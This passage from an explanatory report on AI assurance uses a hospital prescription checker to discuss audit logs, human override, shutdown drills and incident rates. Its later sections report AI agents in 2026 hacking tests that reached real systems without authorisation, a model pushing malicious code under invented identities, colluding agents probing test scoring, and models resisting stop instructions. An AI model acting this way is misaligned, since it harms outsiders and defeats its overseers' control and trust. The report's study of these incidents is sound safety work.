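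To establish how long the pharmacist had, the hospital would need to record when she had authority to stop orders, when this one reached her screen and when the drug became available to the nurse. Whether 22 minutes was enough is partly a judgement, because it is plenty of time for one order but not if 60 others are waiting. Janssen's criterion covers findings of fact about particular events and excludes broader judgements, such as whether a system is fair or robust.

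The argument is close to a tautology, since no one can use a record to answer a question that depends on something the record omits. Janssen accepts that his criterion would be trivial if the logs in use already contained the necessary types and relations. He has planned an experiment to find out how much difference these types and relations make. One panel of experts would receive a plain action log, another would receive the log plus a graph of how information flowed, and a third would receive a record with both types and relations. If the first panel answered the relational questions as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. He has not yet reported results.

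Investigators can also consult staff rotas, the dispensing cabinet's records and witnesses, so the checker's log doesn't have to contain everything. But it should use the same order numbers as the hospital's other systems, and its clock should be synchronised with theirs, so that investigators can combine the records. The criterion is most useful before deployment, when the hospital can list the questions it may have to answer and check whether its records would be enough to tell the possible histories apart.

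Some relations are very hard to record. In one of Janssen's examples, one agent reads confidential documents about a deal and another sends messages to a trading desk. Each action is permitted, but the company breaks the rules if information from the documents reaches the traders. A log can track a file from one agent to the other, but it may not track the information once a model summarises the file or a person copies something from one screen to another. If a model was given both the documents and public news, the log shows that it could have used the documents, but not that it did.

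### Tamper-evident logs

The company and the hospital may both have reasons to alter a record after a patient is harmed. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, and the same record always gives the same code. In a chain, the code for record $r_i$ also depends on the previous code:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

A toy function could multiply the previous code by 31, add the dose in milligrams and keep the last three digits. The chain would start from a code of 1.

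| Order | Original dose | Original code | Altered dose | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 071 | 40 | 071 |
| 2 | 75 | 276 | 57 | 258 |
| 3 | 20 | 576 | 20 | 018 |

Changing the second dose from 75 to 57 changes every code from that point on. An auditor who knows that the last code should be 576 can tell that somebody altered the log. Other doses that give 576 are easy to find with this toy function, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same code.

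The company could still change a dose and recalculate all the later codes. To prevent this, it has to send the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals, for example to the regulator every night. Even then, no one would notice if it altered records made since it last sent a code.

An intact chain also doesn't show that the entries were true when the system wrote them. In the enoxaparin case, it would preserve the laboratory system's false reply that the result from 16 February was the latest. It doesn't reveal events that the system never logged either, but the hospital can look for such gaps by comparing the log with an independent count. If its ordering system shows 1,370 orders for the day and the checker's log shows 1,368, two records are missing.

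### Running the model again

To reconstruct the decision, an investigator has to replay the stored tool results instead of querying the live systems. If the laboratory connection has since been repaired, giving the same order to the checker again would let it receive the newer kidney result and issue a warning, which would make the system look safer than it was.

Even with identical inputs, the model may give a different answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, according to probabilities they calculate. The company can turn this off or record the random numbers, but rounding differences can still change the answer. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds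 to 1,010.

The processors that run language models may add numbers in a different order depending on the hardware, the software and how many other requests they are handling, and the order can affect how the result is rounded. The difference is usually tiny, but if two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Rounding was one likely source of the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

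Engineers can make a model's output repeatable by fixing the order of the calculations, whatever else the processor is doing. This makes the model slower, because the fastest methods adapt the order to the workload. The company would also have to keep the old model, its software and suitable hardware for as long as somebody might need to investigate. A hospital that uses another company's model over the internet may have no control over any of these.

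Inexact reruns are still useful evidence. Suppose the investigator replays the stored enoxaparin case 100 times and the checker passes it 97 times. When the investigator replaces the old kidney result with the new one, the checker warns 98 times out of 100. This is strong evidence that the outdated result caused the miss. If the checker had passed the original case only three times in 100, random variation in the model's output would be a more likely explanation.

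### Proving which model ran

The company states in its log that model 4.2 checked the order, but it could have used a cheaper model at busy times or installed an update without recording it.

Cryptographers have developed proofs that can show whether a particular model gives the recorded output, without revealing the model. The company running the model first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's parameters but keeps them secret. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, so the company can express one run as a set of equations. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed parameters, applied to the recorded input, give the recorded output. Anyone can check the proof, and a properly designed one reveals nothing else about the parameters.

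Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, and the amount grows with the model's size. The method therefore suits a small network that scores risk better than it suits the large language model in the checker. The proof system may also require simplified arithmetic, in which case the company has to show that the simplified model behaves like the one it tested.

Two other approaches are cheaper. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, though the hospital must then trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. An auditor with a copy of the model can also rerun a random sample of cases. If the company had substituted another model for 1% of orders, and the auditor could recognise every substitution, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Because the same model can give different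 outputs when rerun, the auditor needs a rule for how large a difference counts as suspicious. A random sample is also unlikely to include a particular order that harmed a patient.

Proof of the model's identity connects the test results to the system in use. If the commitment in the test report matches the one in the hospital's log, the investigator knows that the company tested the model that the hospital used. Such proof would not have prevented the enoxaparin error, because the correct model ran on an outdated kidney result.

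### What logging costs

Complete records would give the hospital a second copy of much of its patients' medical information, which thieves could steal and staff could misuse. The log could instead refer to each laboratory result, but then the laboratory would have to keep old versions of its data. Deleting personal data also seems to conflict with a hash chain, but the hospital could chain only the records' hashes and store the records elsewhere. It could then delete a record and keep its hash, so auditors could still check the rest of the chain. The system should add a random number to each record before hashing it, or someone could guess a patient's details and test the guess against the hash.

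The company may regard its prompts and retrieval software as trade secrets. If so, it can give the hospital version numbers and codes for these files and keep the files themselves for an investigator. This works only if investigators have a right to see them.

Storage is probably a minor cost for the checker. If each record is 200 kilobytes, a hospital with 500,000 orders a year would need 100 gigabytes for a year's records. Agents that record screens or sensor data need much more. ISO/IEC also warns that logging can slow a system down.

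Reading the records costs far more than storing them. At two minutes each, reading 500,000 records would take almost 17,000 hours a year, the work of about ten full-time pharmacists. Janssen predicts that adding more entries without types and relations will improve oversight less and less. The hospital should still record every order, because nobody knows in advance which one will matter. People can read a sample and use software to search the rest.

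Searching the logs is particularly valuable once an investigator understands a failure. After the enoxaparin case, the hospital could look for every order the checker had passed using an outdated kidney result, and contact the patients before they came to harm. The search would be quick if the log had a separate field for the date of each result. If the date appeared only in the text of the reasoning traces, the hospital might miss some patients.

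## Experiments on human oversight and override

In the enoxaparin case, the log entry "Override: none" records that the pharmacist did not stop the order, but not why. A person can prevent harm from a wrong output only if five steps succeed.

| Step | What has to happen | How it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The pharmacist looks again at an order the checker passed | No warning drew her attention to it |
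| Judge | She concludes that the dose is wrong | She trusted the checker more than her own doubts |
| Authority | She may stop the order | Hospital rules required the doctor's agreement, and he was in surgery |
| Time | She acts before the patient gets the drug | The nurse had already given the injection |
| Compliance | The system carries out her instruction | The order disappeared from the screen, but the drug cabinet still released the dose |

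If $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ succeeds once the earlier steps have, the override works with probability

$$p_1\times p_2\times p_3\times p_4\times p_5$$

If each of the five steps in an override succeeds 95% of the time, the override works about 77% of the time. For it to work 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 98% of the time. A supplier can demonstrate the last step in a minute by pressing a stop button, but that doesn't test the other four.

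### What the draft European standard covers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight, and the draft standard prEN 18229-3 supplies the detail. The German standards body DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to its scope statement, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

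The draft's clauses deal with most of the five steps:

- For noticing, they describe three kinds of oversight: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening when an alert goes off, and monitoring continuously.
- For judging, they cover help with interpreting outputs, training material, and awareness of automation bias and testing for it.
- For time, they cover the reaction timeframe, overloaded overseers, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time.
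- For compliance, they set requirements for four functions: disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and moving the system to a safe state.

The safe state matters most for agents. If a pharmacist halts an agent after it has cancelled a patient's old dose but before it has entered the new one, the patient gets no drug.

Another clause covers oversight that the provider leaves to the deployer. It would apply to the prescription company, which sells the checker but does not employ the hospital's pharmacists.

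The clause on testing for automation bias could be the most valuable, because assessors have tended to treat oversight as a matter of procedure. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into two kinds of checks: controls, which cover procedures and documents, and tests of how a system behaves. It lists several tests for robustness, but all seven of its checks for human oversight are controls. One is to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time. A hospital could pass this check even if its pharmacist has never noticed a reason to take control.

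Spain's AI agency, AESIA, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to help companies until the harmonised standards are ready. An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, also offers guidance on human oversight, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

### What people do with wrong advice

Most experiments test the first two steps together, by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they reject it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

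| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may not carry over to a working hospital. A radiologist might take more care with a real patient, but might also become less alert if the software was wrong once in 1,000 cases instead of 12 times in 40.

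*Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces in which people did better. Software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

In the experiment closest to the checker's situation, Lyell and colleagues (2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*) asked 120 medical students to prescribe for simulated patients, with or without software that warned of errors. Correct warnings helped, but when the software failed to warn about a dangerous prescription, students using it made more errors than students working without it. They seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe, and a busy pharmacist might treat a pass from the checker the same way.

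Language models' fluent explanations may also make wrong advice more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

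NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that 44 doctors took part and about 70% consulted the model. Those who received the flawed recommendations scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the training did not fully protect them. The trial compared overall scores, which include the three cases with sound advice, so it does not show what share of the errors the doctors caught.

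*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a larger simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely and wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without help. The factor of ten is presumably an odds ratio, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. The review also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

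The evidence from everyday practice is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. But nobody planted errors in that output, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have caught them.

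### When people improve the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, and combinations did relatively better at creating content.

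Two of the experiments they discuss suggest why. In one, people classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In the other, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. People who are good at a task can often tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

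The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a human reviewer will more often make decisions worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that fits this pattern, in which fifty doctors diagnosed fictitious patients. Doctors with a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

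But a reviewer can still help when the model is better on average, if she has information the model lacks. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who used a risk score to help decide which reported families to investigate. A software fault had made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. They had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped. In the hospital, a pharmacist who has just spoken to a patient may know about tablets from home that aren't in any record.

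How people work with the model may also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative process. The trial in Pakistan shows that training alone is not enough.

### The catch rate that reviewers need

If a model misses a share $m$ of orders and the hospital can accept a share $t$, reviewers have to catch at least

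$$1-\frac{t}{m}$$

of the misses. Suppose the company's checker turns out to miss one dangerous order in 1,000, ten times its limit, and the company argues that human review makes up the difference. Reviewers would then have to catch 90% of the misses. In a hospital with 500,000 orders a year, that is 450 out of 500.

The experiments did not involve pharmacists reviewing orders, so their results are only a rough guide to what reviewers could achieve:

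| Share of misses caught | Where the figure comes from | Misses left per year | Misses left per 10,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.8% | Inexperienced radiologists | 401 | 8.0 |
| 45.5% | Very experienced radiologists | 273 | 5.5 |
| 75% | Clinicians reading heart traces | 125 | 2.5 |
| 90% | What the hospital needs | 50 | 1.0 |

None of the measured rates is high enough. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of misses would together catch 91% if their mistakes were independent, but they would probably overlook many of the same orders because both see the same reassuring "pass" and the same outdated kidney result.

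Reviewers also have limited time. Even at two minutes each, checking every order would take about ten full-time pharmacists, as many as reading every log record, and would cancel much of the saving that the checker offers. The doctors with a language model in the 2024 trial took 519 seconds per case, more than four times as long, although diagnosing a patient is harder than checking a prescription.

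A reviewer who reads 240 orders a day would encounter one of the checker's dangerous misses about once every four working days, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for objects in artificial images resembling X-rayed baggage. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. The checker's dangerous misses would be about ten times rarer than that, at roughly one in 1,000 orders.

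### The cost of wrong overrides

A reviewer who stops every order would catch all the misses, so a required catch rate also needs a limit on wrong stops. If reviewers catch 90% of the misses but also stop 1% of sound orders, they prevent 450 dangerous orders a year and delay about 5,000 good ones. Most of these delays will be harmless, but if one in 200 causes serious harm, for instance because an antibiotic arrives too late, that is 25 patients seriously harmed each year.

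Staff can also override the checker's correct warnings. Suppose one order in 200 is dangerous, which gives the hospital 2,500 dangerous orders a year. A checker that misses 500 of them warns about the other 2,000. If staff dismiss 10% of those warnings, 200 dangerous orders go through, four times as many as the 50 that remain after a successful review of the passed orders. The company's claim about dangerous misses would not cover these 200, because the checker did warn about them.

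A 10% dismissal rate for warnings would be low by hospital standards. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. Many of those overrides were justified because older alert systems warned about so many trivial problems, but frequent trivial warnings also teach staff to dismiss alerts without reading them. A checker with fewer false alarms would therefore make human override safer and less annoying.

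### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that many of the policies do harm because they let an agency defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If a decision turns out badly, the official gets the blame instead of the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

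The same could happen with the prescription checker. A manager might justify buying a product that misses one dangerous order in 1,000 by saying that a pharmacist reviews every order. After an overdose, the hospital would ask the pharmacist why she had not noticed. Reviewers who caught 45.5% of the misses would still stop more than 220 dangerous orders a year, so their review is well worth having. Green's objection applies when the hospital uses that review to justify a checker it would otherwise reject.

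Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the decision. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency, but a hospital buying one of many software products would need a quicker process than public review. A safety committee could take the public's place if it had the power to refuse the purchase.

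A second response is to send people only the cases where the model is uncertain. Suppose the checker refers the 10,000 orders it is least sure about, and these contain 80% of its 500 misses. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 330 hours a year. One referred order in 25 is dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert. But if they catch 90% of the misses they see, they catch only 72% of all misses, because 100 never reach them. Catching 90% overall would require the referred orders to contain about 95% of the misses and the reviewers to catch about 95% of those. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were often confident when they were wrong, so a hospital should measure what share of misses the referred orders contain before it relies on this method.

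Designers can also change what reviewers see. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice. People liked the most effective designs least, so staff under pressure may look for ways around them. A simpler improvement is to make checking easy. If the screen shows the dose next to the latest kidney result and its date, a pharmacist can spot an outdated result in seconds.

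### How an override could fail a test

Each of these responses might work in a particular hospital. To find out, the hospital can turn "a pharmacist can override the checker" into a claim that a test could refute, such as "reviewers catch at least 90% of dangerous misses, wrongly stop at most 1% of sound orders, and can shut the checker off within ten minutes".

For the first part, testers must plant realistic but dangerous orders, called seeded errors, among the real ones, each with a "pass" from the checker. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine. The hospital's software would have to withdraw each planted order before anyone could dispense the drug. Reviewers should know that some orders are planted but not which ones.

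If reviewers catch all 29 planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that their catch rate is above 90%, assuming the errors are independent. But a team with a true catch rate of 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time. A test with 103 planted errors that allows up to five misses gives the same confidence, and the same team would pass it 59% of the time. Spread over a year, 103 errors add only about one to every 4,900 orders, so they would hardly change how often reviewers see a dangerous order. If testers planted them all in one week, reviewers would be unusually alert and the test would overstate their usual catch rate.

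The planted errors should include kinds that have already caused harm, such as a dose based on an outdated kidney result. The test still covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. The required catch rate also changes with the model. If an update halves the checker's misses to one in 2,000, reviewers need to catch only 80%, but they may become less attentive because they find fewer errors.

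Timed drills test authority, time and compliance. For example, a tester might tell the pharmacist on duty at 2 a.m. on a Sunday that the checker is using weights from the wrong patients. The drill measures how long it takes until the checker has passed its last order and the hospital has gone back to checking by hand. At 57 orders an hour, if stopping the checker takes ten minutes, nine or ten orders get through. Manual checking at two minutes an order would then keep two pharmacists fully occupied, so a hospital with only one on duty cannot safely stop the checker for long. AI models do not always comply when told to stop, so the shutdown should not depend on the model complying.

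Before the tests, the hospital should decide what it will do if it fails them, such as suspending the checker for high-risk drugs. It should also publish the catch rate, the wrong stops, the drill times and the number of attempts. Otherwise a hospital could repeat the drill until it went well and report only the successful attempt.

### California's "kill switch"

California has considered a similar test for whole AI models. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight that asked officials and outside experts how to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Mondaq describes the switch as "government-verified". According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), an independent verification organisation would keep checking that it works.

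CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* points out that the order does not itself require companies to install anything. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. Whether a model can be reliably shut down is among the hardest questions in AI safety governance, according to Jason Goldman, one of the experts Newsom appointed (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

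The resulting recommendations appeared in November. Companies would develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court, and the state would investigate afterwards. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them.

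The proposal is clearest about authority, since it would settle who may order a shutdown and on what grounds. Repeated verification also makes sense because a switch that works today may not work after the developer changes its software. The state would still have to define how quickly a model must stop, which copies the shutdown covers and what counts as stopped before the claim could be refuted. Even with a working switch, officials would have to notice the danger in time to use it.

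A shutdown at this level could itself be a wrong override, and a disruptive one. If the prescription checker ran on the affected model, every hospital using it would have to return to manual checking at the same time. The recommendations would limit the state to the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, so officials might be able to stop a model's agents and leave a medical service running, but only if the developer had already built and tested separate controls for each.

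## Incidents and experience in use

Every claim about the prescription checker depends on assumptions, such as that the laboratory connection returns the latest kidney result. The enoxaparin case showed that this assumption was false, regardless of the checker's test scores. Investigators can use incidents to test earlier claims in this way if they know what the operators had assumed. In 2026 several organisations published enough about their own incidents to make this possible.

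### Anthropic's two accounts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's software gave them access. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were part of the simulation.

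Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the worst incident, Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic edited the evidence shown to the model and reran the model from points in the transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the task.

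Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. Anthropic had also assumed that its pre-release tests would reveal misbehaviour this serious, but wrote that "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us". It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its trace monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would have accepted the model's argument that nothing real was at stake.

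### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during another test of hacking skills. The test relied on keeping the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

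A safety argument that treated each agent as a separate risk would have failed here. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of attacking, about 12 would attack on average, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to do so.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own incident. Taylor points out that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to the test. A developer that reports no incidents may have had some without knowing.

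An agent can also cause trouble without hacking anything. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, asked to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Whoever wrote the model's instructions had assumed that a list of prohibited actions would cover the harmful ones. The list included logging in and making purchases, but did not generally prohibit submitting forms.

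### One attack, two analyses

UK AISI had an incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also did not specifically instruct the models not to deceive people, because models trained to respect limits had not clearly needed such an instruction.

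In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Faulty instructions had made some of the exercises look impossible to solve within the rules, but the model misbehaved in some runs even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

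UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October, both of which replayed the transcript of the most serious run in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments, in which researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually stated, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

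The model often justified the attack with poor arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was a simulated character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported continuing. They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, though they are not certain of the cause.

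They then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, repeating each exercise two to five times per model, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
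| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. Opus 4.8's score may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text the model could handle.

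Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's replay, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Brinsa describes the other three as newer models.

The two organisations disagree about what caused the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Brinsa adds that Anthropic doubts the newer models behaved better because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic has some separate evidence for its view, having reported in September that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training.

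UK AISI is less confident because Anthropic's later models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Better training and better recognition of tests would both produce low attack rates in a simulation, but only better training would reliably produce them in real use.

UK AISI's caution is the better basis for an assurance claim, even if Anthropic turns out to be right. If a newer model never attacked in 300 runs but suspected a test in 240 of them, the other 60 runs would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an attack rate of almost 5% when the model doesn't suspect a test.

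Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, Astra wrote that the results from its software tools were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case its 32% attack rate would overstate how often it would attack in a real exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated when they were real.

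### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

The results also depend heavily on the scenario. When Anthropic simulated its own Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's 100 exercises, the same models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. Neither figure measures how often these models cause harm in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often users put them in similar situations.

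Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times a system could have failed as well as how many times it did. UK AISI has both counts for its exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because UK AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents discovered and used.

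Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After it discovered a fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

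### Miles driven

Automated driving has a much better denominator for incident rates, because companies can count the miles their cars drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles cars would have to drive to support a safety claim. The US had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Under the same bound used for failure-free testing, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

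Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. However, the researchers work for Waymo, and the mileage was too small to compare death rates. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over that distance.

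Much of the debate about such studies concerns which human drivers to compare the cars with:

- **Roads.** National averages include motorways and rural roads, where Waymo drove little or not at all in the period studied. Kusano and colleagues used crashes on similar roads in the same cities and adjusted for where the taxis drove.
- **Unreported crashes.** Companies must report many minor crashes that human drivers never report to the police. The US road-safety regulator estimates that police records omit 32% of injury crashes. Correcting for this raises the human rate by 47%, so an 80% reduction with the correction would be only 71% without it.
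- **Drivers and cars.** The average includes drunk drivers and old cars, while a taxi passenger might otherwise have had a sober driver in a new one. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars.

These adjustments can change the size of the benefit, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Studies without mileage data are harder to interpret. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared crash records of automated and human-driven cars and found that the odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated ones. They had no count of miles at each time of day, so automated cars driving more at those hours could account for part of the difference.

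AI agents have no obvious unit of use equivalent to a mile travelled. A developer could count tasks, but most offer little opportunity for serious harm. It would be more useful to count only the tasks in which an agent had access to outside systems, and to report separately those in which the permitted approach failed, because Mythos 5's attacks tended to follow such failures.

### Monitoring after release

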